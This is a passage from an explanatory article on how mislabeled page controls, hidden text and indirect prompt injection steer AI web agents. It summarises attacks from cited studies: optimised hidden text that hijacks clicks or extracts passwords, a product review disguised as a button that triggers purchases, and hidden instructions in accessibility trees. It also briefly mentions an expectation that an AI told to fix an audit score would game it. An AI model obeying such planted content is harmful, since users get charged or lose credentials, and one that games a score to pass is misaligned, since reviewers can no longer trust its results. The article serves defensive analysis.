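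The address form becomes riskier if the user asks the agent to leave without saving. The agent clicks "Cancel", and the site overwrites the old address with whatever is in the field. The agent may still be able to restore the old address from an earlier snapshot.

Suppose the names of the two large buttons on the checkout page are swapped, and the user decides against the kettle. The agent clicks "Cancel", and the shop charges £37.00 to the card. The next snapshot begins "Thank you for your order", which is a much clearer sign of the mistake than an old address on an account page, but it appears only after the card has been charged. If the shop allows cancellations for an hour, an agent that notices in time can still cancel the order, but it can't take back a message it has sent or restore a file the site has permanently deleted.

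For actions like these, the agent needs evidence before it clicks. Sending several actions in one turn makes this harder. If the agent clicks "Save" on the address form and places the order in the same turn, the order goes through before the agent reads the next snapshot.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* recommends asking the user for consent at the riskiest steps, such as those with effects outside the page. That would help only if the request describes what the button does. If a button that charges the user's card is labeled "Cancel" in the accessibility tree, and the agent asks "Click 'Cancel'?", a user who wants to cancel will agree and be charged.

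### A sighted person, a screen-reader user and an agent

The swapped names don't affect a sighted person with a mouse, who sees "Save" and clicks it. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave two people both the screenshots and the false text that the models received, the pair followed the text only 3% of the time.

A screen-reader user hears the same false names that the agent reads and would probably make the same first click, but the two behave differently afterwards. The blind participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study habitually waited for the screen reader to finish, repeated an action to confirm its result, and listened for words such as "Saved" or "Submitted" before moving on. When something went wrong, they usually corrected the last step and carried on, while the keyboard-only agent often repeated a long series of keystrokes or started again.

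This caution takes time. Blind participants needed an average of 211 seconds per task, compared with 92 for sighted participants, though much of the difference came from navigating each page by keyboard. Blind participants completed about 85% of the tasks, and sighted participants completed 99%. Checking also wouldn't catch every false label, because if a page never announces the result of an action, a blind user has no more information than an agent.

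An agent gets the whole page at once and can compare every name with every other, which gives it an advantage over a person using a screen reader, who hears one item at a time. An agent's success on a badly labeled page is therefore not a sign that blind people can use it. Steenhout (2026), in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?*, argues that a test with an agent shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup, and does not measure the mental effort a person would need.

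People can also remember a false label from earlier visits. The woman who used the dental website knew about its false label, so she had at least a chance of avoiding it, and she could have complained to the dentist. An agent that starts each session afresh has neither option. As Zecchini points out, its failures usually produce no support request, and the user may see only a message that the task couldn't be completed. The site's owner doesn't learn of the problem, so the label stays and the agent makes the same click on the next visit. Anyone who wrote a false label on purpose could exploit this predictability.

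## Can a page's labels be written to steer agents on purpose?

A site owner can steer agents by misdescribing a control, or by hiding instructions in its name or description. Suppose a checkout page offers delivery insurance, with buttons that read "Add insurance" and "No thanks". If the owner swaps the buttons' accessible names, an agent that tries to decline the insurance as its user asked will buy it. The owner could instead hide an instruction in a button's description, telling AI assistants to accept the insurance, but this works only on an agent that obeys the page over its user. Hiding instructions in content that an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection.

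The two tricks need different defences. A developer can train a model to treat page text as information and ignore any orders in it. That training doesn't help against swapped names, because a name is information that an agent has to rely on to operate a page through the accessibility tree.

Researchers have studied hidden instructions far more than deliberately false labels. The direct evidence on false labels still comes from the few tests in which agents pressed "Cancel" to save a document or clicked the element that a falsified list had misnamed. A study of advertising comes closest to a commercial test of steering by label, although its labels were true.

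### Hidden text that made advertisements clickable

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian newspaper's website and filled the copy with advertisements. They gave agents ten tasks on it, such as taking out a digital subscription or looking for discount codes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running in the Browser Use framework, each attempted every task ten times, for a total of 300 trials. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots.

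At first, the three Browser Use agents never clicked the banners at the sides of the page in 120 runs that involved a subscription. They used the "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen or the "Subscribe" link at the top, except in one run where Gemini typed the subscription page's address directly.

The researchers then removed the strip and tried several changes to the banners. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which each model clicked a banner.

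| Change to the banners | Visible on the screen? | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" drawn into the picture | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A real HTML button laid over the picture | yes | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| An ARIA name or description | no | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Off-screen text | no | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Off-screen text that ARIA removes from the tree | no | 0 | 3 | 10 |

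Off-screen text worked best, with clicks in 29 of 30 runs. A publisher could have used it to move nearly all of these agents from the header link to a banner without any change a sighted reader would notice. ARIA attributes were much less predictable, since one model always clicked and another never did.

The hidden text, which was accurate, described the banners as clickable and summarized their content. The experiment shows that text people can't see can attract an agent to a control, but it didn't test what happens when that text is false.

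It also only partly tests the accessibility tree. The text in the last row isn't in the tree, yet Gemini clicked the banner every time, so the framework was probably passing on text from the DOM as well. An agent that reads only accessibility-tree snapshots would get the ARIA names and the ordinary off-screen text. Operator didn't click the banner in any version the researchers gave it, but they didn't test it with the hidden text, which a screenshot can't contain.

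All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the click rates are weak evidence about current agents. There seems to be no published replication with newer models. The nearest later evidence is *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative designs. Browser Use agents avoided pop-up advertisements much better than people did, perhaps because the close button was obscure on the screen but had its own entry in the agent's input. But they did worse than screenshot agents on advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. In some of those cases, the framework's box around the fake button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the publisher's disclosure was not attached to the element the agent was choosing.

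Some businesses already pay to reach agents through text. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) looked for advertisements in the results that outside tools return to agents over the Model Context Protocol. They identified 173 advertising networks that target agents, but found advertisements on only 0.57% of 101,363 open tool endpoints. Of those advertisements, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. This market is separate from page labels and still small, but it is some evidence that businesses have a reason to write for agents.

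### Instructions that the user doesn't see

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. How often such text works depends heavily on the model and on what the attacker knows.

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested an agent that read pages through the accessibility tree and ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They assumed the attacker could place text somewhere in the page's HTML and knew which model the agent used. A program searched for text that would make the model return one chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement, regardless of what the user had asked for. The text doesn't have to look like an order to a person, because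 the search keeps any text that works.

The researchers tested the attack on five real websites, with 200 different user requests for each. The agent took the action they had chosen at least 83% of the time on every site. They also searched for a single text that would work across many login pages. The agent gave away a username or password on six of the eleven pages they had not used in that search.

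The text from the five websites failed on two other small models, so an attacker would have to prepare text for each model or find text that works on several. Requests with a single obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo, were also harder to hijack. The 83% shouldn't be read as an estimate for current commercial agents, because the models behind them are much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

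An older experiment separates the effect of alt text from that of on-screen content. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) showed agents pop-ups that claimed to be part of the user's task and asked for a click. Averaged across the models and settings tested, agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where it appeared. Some agents received the accessibility tree along with the screenshot, and for these the pop-up's alt text repeated the deception.

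When the researchers emptied the alt text, GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on desktop tasks fell from 91.8% to 68.1%, and GPT-4o's on web tasks fell from 62.1% to 42.9%. The alt text therefore added about 19 to 24 percentage points, but roughly 70% of the effect remained without it. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to attribute all of an attack's success to hidden text.

The pop-ups also worked much better when the attacker knew what the user wanted. When the researchers replaced the user's real request with a guess based on the screen, GPT-4o's click rate on web tasks fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. A shop would find it easier to guess, because most people on a checkout page want to pay and many want to refuse the extras.

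*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of hidden and visible instructions, using Android phones. The researchers built an app that displayed harmless text and exposed an instruction only through the accessibility tree. A user asked the agent to summarize what the app showed. The hidden instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number, which identifies the software version, and report it. The researchers placed similar instructions in notifications, calendar entries, a web page's terms and conditions, and several other places. They tested two agent frameworks, each with two open models. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent found and reported the number.

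| Framework and model | Text only in the tree | Text in a web page's terms | Average of all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 35B | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 35B | 40% | 80% | 15% |

Hidden text was about as effective as text in the terms and conditions with MobileRun, and possibly less effective with Mobile-Use. An attacker would therefore hide an instruction to keep the user from noticing it, since hiding it did not make either agent more likely to follow it.

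The Mobile-Use figures for individual routes rest on five trials each. Two successes in five could reflect a true rate from about 5% to 85%, so the differences in the last two rows may be due to chance. The 40% counts only the two trials in which the agent finished carrying out the hidden instruction. It understates the problem, because the agent started to do so in four of the five. Adding screenshots did not consistently protect MobileRun. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of text came from and checking any move to another app against the user's request, but they haven't tested these defences across the benchmark.

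Leading commercial models are much better at ignoring injected instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on GPT-5.2 through simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. Only 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that gave the agent false data and no instructions.

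### A product review that passed for a button

The same team used false data to make web agents press the wrong buttons. In their demonstration, the website is legitimate and the attacker has only an ordinary account that can post product reviews.

The attack works because an agent receives a page's structure and content as one stretch of text, with reviews appearing among the entries for buttons. The program can still tell them apart using its table of references, but the model receives only the text and has to infer from its layout where a review ends and the next element begins. A review written to resemble a button's entry can therefore pass for a real button.

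In the demonstration, the user asked for a summary of the reviews on a shopping page. The fake entry appeared to be a "Read More" button, but it carried the reference of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. To get more reviews, the model issued a click on that reference. The program looked up the reference in its table and clicked "Buy Now", which bought the product.

A stranger had in effect given the shop's Buy Now button a false name without changing the page's code. The agent kept to its task of summarizing the reviews but was wrong about what the button did, just as it would be on a page with swapped names.

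The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's coding tool Antigravity, which can also browse, and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Anthropic has published little about how Claude in Chrome works, but this result indicates that the extension can read a page as a text list of elements and click them by reference. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but its message didn't identify the element, so the user couldn't tell the click from a legitimate one.

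Choi and colleagues also tested six models on artificial page data in Nanobrowser's format. The fake button fooled Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in a third of the trials, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini in all of them. These rates measure how easily a model confuses content with structure, and a finished product may do better or worse.

OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the attack because it gave elements random references, which a reviewer can't predict. Random references also reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all six models, except when the attacker guessed the right reference, which raised it back to between 60% and 100%. The researchers' references were six random characters long. If each character can be any lowercase letter or digit, there are about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possibilities, too many for guessing to be a practical threat.

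Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the team's reports, which covered coding agents as well as browsers. Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection*, a short note on the laboratory's website, that the attack still works on recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Claude in Chrome left beta in August 2026 with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). It is unclear whether those defences cover fake page elements. A defence against injected instructions may still miss false data. When researchers tested one filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, it caught 35% of the injected instructions and none of the 108 attacks with false data.

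### When the attacker owns the page

None of these success rates measures how often a site owner's false label would work. The attackers in the experiments mostly had to get around an obstacle. The reviewer had to make a comment look like a button, and Johnson and colleagues' attacker had to find text that worked on one particular model. A site owner writes the name of every control and knows what each one does, so they could swap two names without an exploit.

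That also makes some of the defences irrelevant. Random references stop a reviewer from referring to somebody else's button, but they don't help on a page with swapped names, where the references are still correct. *What It Is, Not What It Says* proposes judging a click partly by where the element came from, but the insurance button belongs to the shop, so its origin would not look suspicious.

The experiment with reviews is still relevant to false labels, because both deceive an agent about what each button does. If a stranger can do this through a comment, a shop could probably do it at least as easily through the button's own name. The direct tests of false names also suggest this, although they cover few agents.

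An owner might also be able to show the false names only to agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a system that tells web agents apart by the timing of their requests, their network connections and their behaviour on the page. One of the project's test pages is a quiz whose answer buttons have HTML labels that don't match the visible text. The researchers added the mismatch to see whether an agent goes by the visible text or the labels. A shop could use the same harmless-looking quiz to find out which visitors would be fooled by a false name.

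One objection is that a dishonest owner can lie in visible text, and there is good evidence that this works. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied ordinary web pages and added a pop-up that falsely presented logging in as necessary to continue. The attacker didn't know what the user had asked for, yet agents entered sensitive information into a fake login page in 86% of trials on average.

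A truthful, visible offer can also lead an agent to spend money. On the copied newspaper site, a promotion offered subscribers the chance to win a trip. When Nitu and colleagues asked agents to find and enter sweepstakes, the agents bought a paid subscription in 27 of 30 runs, using made-up card details supplied in the prompt. The users in this scenario hadn't said they were willing to pay to enter.

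False labels probably give site owners little power over agents that they don't already have. Their advantage is that customers don't normally see them, whereas they can photograph a misleading pop-up and complain. Models sometimes recognize a misleading pop-up too. In the newspaper experiment, agents accepted an ordinary cookie pop-up that blocked the page in 28 of 30 runs, but they never accepted a version full of false urgency and dubious statistics. Swapped names contain no exaggerated language that might lead a model to refuse.

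A person watching the screen would see nothing wrong with the page. Suppose a user watches the agent reach the insurance offer, where the visible buttons read "Add insurance" and "No thanks", and press "Add insurance". The user would probably blame the agent and complain to its maker, and a screenshot would show nothing wrong with the shop's page. Sighted customers who use the site themselves get what they click on, so the shop doesn't lose their trust. To detect the mislabeling, someone would have to save the accessibility-tree snapshot or the HTML and compare it with a screenshot.

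Hidden instructions and swapped names are equally invisible on the screen, but a hidden instruction is much harder to explain away once somebody finds it. A developer could easily swap two names by accident, but wouldn't accidentally write an instruction for AI assistants to buy insurance.

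## Does adding a screenshot solve the problem?

A screenshot gives an agent the evidence it needs to catch a false label, but the agent may not use it. In tests where the screenshot and the page's text conflicted, models that could read the screenshot correctly still often followed the false text. Developers get better results by building checks around the model, such as taking a close-up image of a button just before an important click. These checks take time, and some stop the agent from finishing its task.

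### Seeing the right word and hitting the right button

On the checkout page, element e11 displays the word "Cancel" but is named "Continue" in the accessibility tree. An agent using a screenshot can read "Cancel" but has to work out where to click, whereas the tree gives an agent the exact target under the name "Continue".

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They always gave it a screenshot and a list of elements from the same phone screens, and changed only how it had to specify its target. The list was accurate in some trials and misnamed the target in others.

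| How the model specifies its target | Wrong clicks, accurate list | Wrong clicks, false list | Clicks that follow the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 50% | 11% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 84% | 64% |
| Position in the list | 4% | 95% | 90% |
| Text label | 2% | 100% | 98% |

Coordinates protected the model from most false labels but made its clicks less accurate. If a fraction *q* of labels were false, its error rate would be 43% + 7%·*q* with coordinates and 4% + 91%·*q* with list positions. Coordinates would therefore produce fewer errors only if more than about 46% of labels were false.

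A model trained to click does much better. On simple web tasks, UGround-7B clicked the right element 94% of the time with an accurate list, and its error rate with a false list was 5%. General models that chose from the list were right 99% of the time when it was accurate but almost always wrong when it was false. By the same arithmetic, clicking by coordinates would be more accurate once about one label in twenty was false. Real sites probably have far fewer false labels than that, but the calculation weights all mistakes equally, and a developer might accept many stray clicks to avoid one that charges a card.

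Coordinates do not protect against an element that exists only in the list. When the researchers added such an element and asked the Qwen model for it by name, the model still returned a position in 84% of trials.

Screenshot agents have their own biases, which come from a page's appearance. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the look of one item on copies of pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, but kept its text the same. Four agents then browsed each version 50 times and picked an item. A strongly coloured background raised the item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging the item also increased its clicks, while moving it down the page reduced them. OpenAI's agent chose the item in 36.4% of trials on the original pages and in 5.5% when it was in a sidebar. Font style and text colour had no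 consistent effect.

A shop could therefore steer a screenshot agent with a bright colour, which an accessibility-tree snapshot would leave out. But the agents in this study were choosing between products, where there was no right answer. The study doesn't show that a large green button would lead an agent to click it after the agent had already decided to cancel.

### Which source do models trust?

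A hybrid agent can notice a false label only if it compares the screenshot with the accessibility tree, and its next action depends on which one the model relies on. Early research on such conflicts used ordinary images and text instead of web pages. In *Words or Vision* (2025), models given an image and contradictory text tended to follow the text, which the researchers called "blind faith in text". This tendency was stronger in open models than in commercial ones. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports that some models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, instead followed the image even when asked about the caption.

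*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) could reconcile these findings. The researchers blurred the images and corrupted the text by varying amounts, and the models gave more weight to whichever source was more reliable. On this account, models mostly follow text because it is usually the stronger evidence, although a model can also be biased towards one source.

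If that is right, hybrid agents should follow the tree when it conflicts with the screenshot. The model receives the accessible name as clean text next to the element's reference, while the visible word "Cancel" may take up a tiny part of a large screenshot.

Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to read an element that had false text in the page's structure but not on the screen. With only the screenshot, the models were right 85% to 93% of the time. With both the screenshot and the page's structure, they gave the false text 41% to 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave it 55% of the time, and switched to it in about half of the cases that it had read correctly from the screenshot. The four open models gave the false text just as often on elements they could read in a close-up, so difficulty reading the screenshot doesn't explain the errors.

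The models were less easily misled about an element's type. When a phone screen showed an icon or a switch but the structure listed a text label, five of the seven models followed the screen 80% to 98% of the time. A hybrid agent may therefore catch a false role more easily than a false name, at least when the two kinds of element look different.

When GPT-5.4 only had to report what it saw, telling it that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its false answers from 55% to 10%, and just putting the image before the text cut them to 24%. But a similar instruction barely changed the behaviour of four open models that had to click an element by its position in the list. They followed the false text on 92% to 97% of trials with the instruction and 93% to 98% without it.

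The difference makes sense because an agent must return a number to press "Save", and the numbers are next to the names in the list, not on the screenshot. The click test did not include GPT-5.4, and newer models may be better at matching the screenshot to the list.

### Do agents with both views complete more tasks?

The best comparison of screenshots alone with the accessibility tree alone favours the tree, but it doesn't include an agent that used both. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, gave the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. The model completed 7.0% of them with screenshots and 15.6% with the accessibility tree written out as a list. When the researchers' program shortened the tree and sorted it into regions, the model completed 20.7% and used about 22% as many input tokens as with the full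 list.

All three rates are low, although the model had two attempts at each task. It was an open model of moderate size with a limit of 15 steps, and inaccurate clicking may have lowered the screenshot version's rate in particular. The ranking might not hold for the best current agents.

One task shows how both the screenshot and the full tree can fail even when no label is false. A privacy consent dialog covered the page of a flight-booking site. The screenshot agent saw the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. The agent with the full tree kept trying to use the controls behind the dialog. It did not recognise that the dialog was blocking the page, because the tree listed the dialog's controls alongside everything else. The compressed tree set the dialog apart, and the agent using it first tried to close the dialog, then switched on the necessary options and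 confirmed.

A hybrid agent could in principle have used the screenshot to notice the dialog and the accessibility tree to press its buttons. Compressing the tree could address the same problem using fewer resources, but it still relies on labels that may be false. The compression program recognises dialogs partly by words such as "cookie" and "accept" in the names of their controls, so it might miss a dialog whose controls are mislabeled.

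Evidence is mixed on whether agents do better with both accessibility data and screenshots. Liu and colleagues found that TACTILE, which merges accessibility data with text read from the screen, raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex on Mac desktop tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten percentage points in apps with good accessibility data and under six in the others. Vardanyan reports that a hybrid agent completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with about 50% for earlier agents, but those agents also differed from it in many other ways. Two studies of attacks also recorded ordinary task success, and neither found that agents did better with both sources.

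### Do agents with both views resist attacks better?

These studies used injected instructions, and their results appear to disagree. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted text on a copy of Google Calendar that urged the agent to click a link or button leading to another site. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9 of 104 trials with only the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot as well. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few trials, the true effect of the screenshot could be anything from about 6 percentage points fewer successful attacks to 10 points more.

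In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) placed harmful instructions in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. Their agents normally worked from screenshots, but the researchers also tested them with the accessibility tree added. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded: screenshot only | Attacks that succeeded: with tree | User's task completed: screenshot only | User's task completed: with tree |
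|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Operator, safety checks ignored | 30.9% | 20.7% | not given | not given |
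| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% | 76.8% | 60.6% |

Adding the accessibility tree lowered attack success for every agent except Operator with its checks on, where few attacks succeeded even without the tree. It also lowered success on the users' own tasks, so part of the improvement may come from the agents being less capable. Lower capability can't explain all of it, because the agents also tried to carry out the injected instructions less often. GPT-4o tried to in 79% of attacks, down from 92%.

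The two results are compatible because Korgul and colleagues added a screenshot to an agent that already had the text, while Liao and colleagues added the text to an agent that had only a screenshot. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents recognise an injected instruction more easily when they receive it as text. If so, adding the tree should help, and adding a screenshot to the tree should make little difference. The studies also used different models, sites and attacks, so this explanation remains a guess.

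We can learn little about false labels from either result. The injected instructions appeared in the same words on the screen and in the tree, so an agent that compared the two would have found nothing wrong. When a label is false, the main clue is a mismatch between the screen and the tree. A hybrid agent therefore has more to gain from the screenshot in this case than it had in either experiment, provided that something prompts it to compare the two.

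### Checks that a developer can build in

The cheapest measure is to put the visible text beside the accessible name in the snapshot. The program that writes the snapshot can take the button's own text from the DOM, or read it from the image, and print it wherever the two differ:

```
- button "Continue" shows="Cancel" [ref=e11]
```

When an element's accessibility label differs from its visible text, the agent's list of elements could include both. This would add a few tokens for each mismatch, and the model would no longer have to match a screenshot to the list. Taking the visible text from the DOM is quick, but it can include off-screen words and omits words that are part of an image. Reading the text from the screenshot avoids both problems but is slower and sometimes gets words wrong. TACTILE does something similar on the desktop, recording whether each entry came from the accessibility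 data, the screen or both. Its gains came on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often a model would pick the right word when the label and the visible text conflict.

Just before the click, the program can also crop the button from the screenshot and have a model check whether the image shows what the agent wants to press. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of this check on false lists. If the image doesn't match, one version refuses the click, and the other goes on to search the screen for an element that does match. The ranges in the table cover four open models.

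| Measure | Clicks that follow the false text | Wrong or refused clicks | Extra model queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Close-up, then refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Close-up, then search | 28–43% | 56–75% | 1.8–2.0 |

Refusing prevented most of the harm, but the agent didn't do what the user wanted. Searching let it finish some of the tasks, though it failed on more than half. When the list was accurate, searching changed the results by at most four percentage points. On crowded phone screens, the agent needed 3.3 to 5.5 queries per action.

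If a purchase takes 20 clicks and each check takes two queries, checking every click adds 40 queries, while checking only the two most important clicks adds four. But the program has to know which clicks matter, and it may rely on the elements' names to decide. Vardanyan describes a safeguard that blocks clicks on elements whose labels include "refund" or "delete" unless they are explicitly confirmed. This safeguard would not block a delete button named "Continue", so the program should search the visible text for these words as well as the name.

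On the checkout page, the user wants to buy the kettle, and the agent has chosen e11 because its name is "Continue". The snapshot shows both that name and the visible text "Cancel", so a careful model might not click. If it tries to, the program would find "cancel" in the visible text, treat the click as consequential and take a close-up screenshot. The screenshot would show "Cancel", which doesn't fit the user's goal, so the program would either refuse the click or search for a better match and find "Place order".

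If the agent clicks e11 anyway, it can check the next page, see that the basket is empty, and fill it again. If the Place order button had a false name, the same check would come too late, because the order would already have been placed.

Checking the page after every action also takes time. In Vardanyan's test, an agent filled in a 28-field form in 104.5 seconds when it could send several actions at once and in 245.1 seconds when it dealt with each field separately. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent fill in fields in batches but end each batch before any button that submits, pays, deletes or cancels.

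### How many alarms would be false?

Most differences between a control's name and its visible text are harmless, so a program that flags all of them will mostly raise false alarms. A typical case is a button that shows "Search" and is named "Search products". The program could ignore a difference when one text contains the other, as Zhang and colleagues did when they looked for mismatches on live sites. But this rule, like W3C's test rule, would miss a false name such as "Cancel gift wrap".

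The table compares the two rules on 10,000 controls with visible text. The counts are invented.

| Visible text and name | Number of controls | Flagged if the texts differ at all | Flagged if neither contains the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search", "Search products" (harmless) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| "Submit", "Send form" (harmless) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| "Cancel", "Continue" (false) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "Cancel", "Cancel gift wrap" (false) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
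| Total flagged | | 585 | 84 |

Under the strict rule, 580 of the 585 alarms are false. The looser rule cuts the false alarms to 80 but misses one of the five false labels, so only about one alarm in 21 is correct.

That ratio is less of a problem than it seems, because the agent needs to deal with an alarm only when it is about to click the flagged control. If its clicks are a fair sample of the controls, a task with 20 clicks would produce an average of 1.2 alarms under the strict rule and 0.17 under the looser one, or about one every six tasks. Responding to an alarm with a close-up takes only a query or two, so even the strict rule would be practical. But interrupting the user on every task would soon teach people to click "yes" without reading.

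### Asking the user

Asking the user makes the most sense before an irreversible step or when the close-up is inconclusive. In Liao and colleagues' main test, attack success against Operator fell from 30.9% to 7.6% with two checks in place, one that asked the user to approve critical actions and one that looked for injected instructions. Because the result combines both checks, it doesn't show how much asking the user helped by itself.

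However, most of the benefit may have come from the injection check. The researchers reviewed 50 of the most dangerous attacks by hand and found that the injection check had stopped 30 and the request for approval only three. They also counted an attack as blocked whenever a check interrupted it, which assumes that the user always notices the problem and says no. A false label contains no instruction for the injection check to find, so the user would have to catch it.

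The user can't tell that a button is mislabeled from a confirmation request that repeats only the false name, such as "Click 'Continue'?" The program could show a close-up of the button and write, "This button reads 'Cancel' on screen, but it's labeled 'Continue' in the page's code. Should I press it?" The user can answer that in a second or two, but has to be present.

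## Who can find and fix false labels, and should sites write labels for agents?

A site's owner is in the best position to find a false label, because the owner can read the code and knows what each control should do. The usual checking tools mostly test whether a control has a name and can't check whether that name is accurate. Checkers built on language models can judge meaning, but there is little evidence yet on how well they catch mislabeled buttons. The best repair is often to delete an aria-label and let the browser use the visible text. Extra labels written for agents can also be wrong, which is a reason to be wary of adding them.

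### What rule-based checkers test

Rule-based checkers, such as axe-core and WAVE, apply fixed tests to a page's code. Without interpreting the words, they can test whether a control has a name and whether a reference is valid, for instance whether an aria-labelledby attribute points to something that exists on the page. They can also report a fault if a control's name doesn't contain its visible text.

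| What is on the page | Does it have a name? | Does the name contain the visible text? | Is the name false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gear icon without a name | fails | nothing to compare | no, it is missing |
| "Save" and "Cancel" with swapped names | passes | fails | yes |
| "Cancel", named "Cancel gift wrap", which cancels the order | passes | passes | yes |
| "Add to cart", named "Add blue kettle to cart" | passes | fails | no |
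| A picture showing "110VAC", with the alt text "230VAC" | passes | nothing to compare | yes |

The last example comes from *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?* (Cerovac, 2026) and concerns a hypothetical picture in a home appliance manual. Someone who relied on the picture's alt text could destroy the appliance, even though the page would pass an automatic check.

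Comparing names with visible text is the only one of these tests that catches the swapped pair, and most developers never see its result. Deque University rates the fault's impact on users as serious but classes the rule as experimental. In the source code of Lighthouse 13.3.0, Google puts this rule in a hidden group and gives experimental rules a weight of zero, while a serious fault under an established rule normally has a weight of seven. A page full of mismatched names can therefore get a perfect accessibility score, and Lighthouse's report won't show them. Lighthouse still runs the test, which is presumably how Clarke and Mehrnezhad could count mismatches on sites with cookie notices.

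Google can fairly keep the rule out of the score because most mismatches are harmless. There seems to be less reason to leave the mismatches out of the report, where a developer could review them.

### Google's audit for agents

In 2026, Google added a category called Agentic Browsing to Lighthouse, with six audits that test how well a site works for agents. One covers the accessibility tree, and three cover WebMCP, a proposed way for sites to offer functions directly to agents. Another measures how much the layout shifts, and the last checks for llms.txt, a file that summarizes the site for language models.

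Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* explains that the agentic browsing category shows the number of checks passed instead of a score out of 100, because standards for agents are still emerging. A site doesn't lose marks for lacking AI features. DebugBear, a company that sells website monitoring, found that example.com, a nearly empty placeholder page, passes 2 of 2 checks.

Google's audit of the accessibility tree checks that every interactive element has a name, that roles and parent-child relationships are valid, and that no working control is hidden from the tree. Cerovac looked up the audit's source code and lists its 33 rules. Fourteen require an element, or the page itself, to have a name or title, and most of the rest concern the correct use of ARIA. The audit should therefore catch the nameless gear icon and a Cancel button hidden from the tree with aria-hidden, but none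 of its rules compares a name with the visible text.

A page with its Save and Cancel labels swapped would pass an automated accessibility check just as a correctly labeled page would. Both elements are real buttons, so their roles are valid, and each has a name and isn't hidden.

Google tells developers that Lighthouse can help verify that a page has a "complete" accessibility tree. The only labeling fault it mentions there is a missing label, and it doesn't claim that Lighthouse detects false ones. But a developer who sees a full pass in a category named for agents could easily assume that agents will press the right buttons.

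The audit may also encourage false labels if a team treats it as a target, since any name will pass. Cerovac expects that an AI told to fix a score will eventually do so, but leave a page that people still can't use.

### Checkers built on language models

A language model can recognize that "Save" and "Cancel" are opposites, or read "110VAC" in a picture. In *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that combines such a model with tools for operating the page. For each WCAG criterion, the checker looks for elements that might violate it and settles the clear cases with fixed rules. The model judges the rest against a written rubric. If it needs more evidence, it can call a tool, for example to take a picture of an element, press a key or get the output of a simulated screen reader.

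The researchers developed InterA11y on 682 test cases, where it found 76.4% of the faults. They then tested it on 197 elements from 54 real web pages, which accessibility experts had examined. They also gave the same rubrics to two general web agents, Browser Use and AgentLab, and tested each with and without InterA11y's tools.
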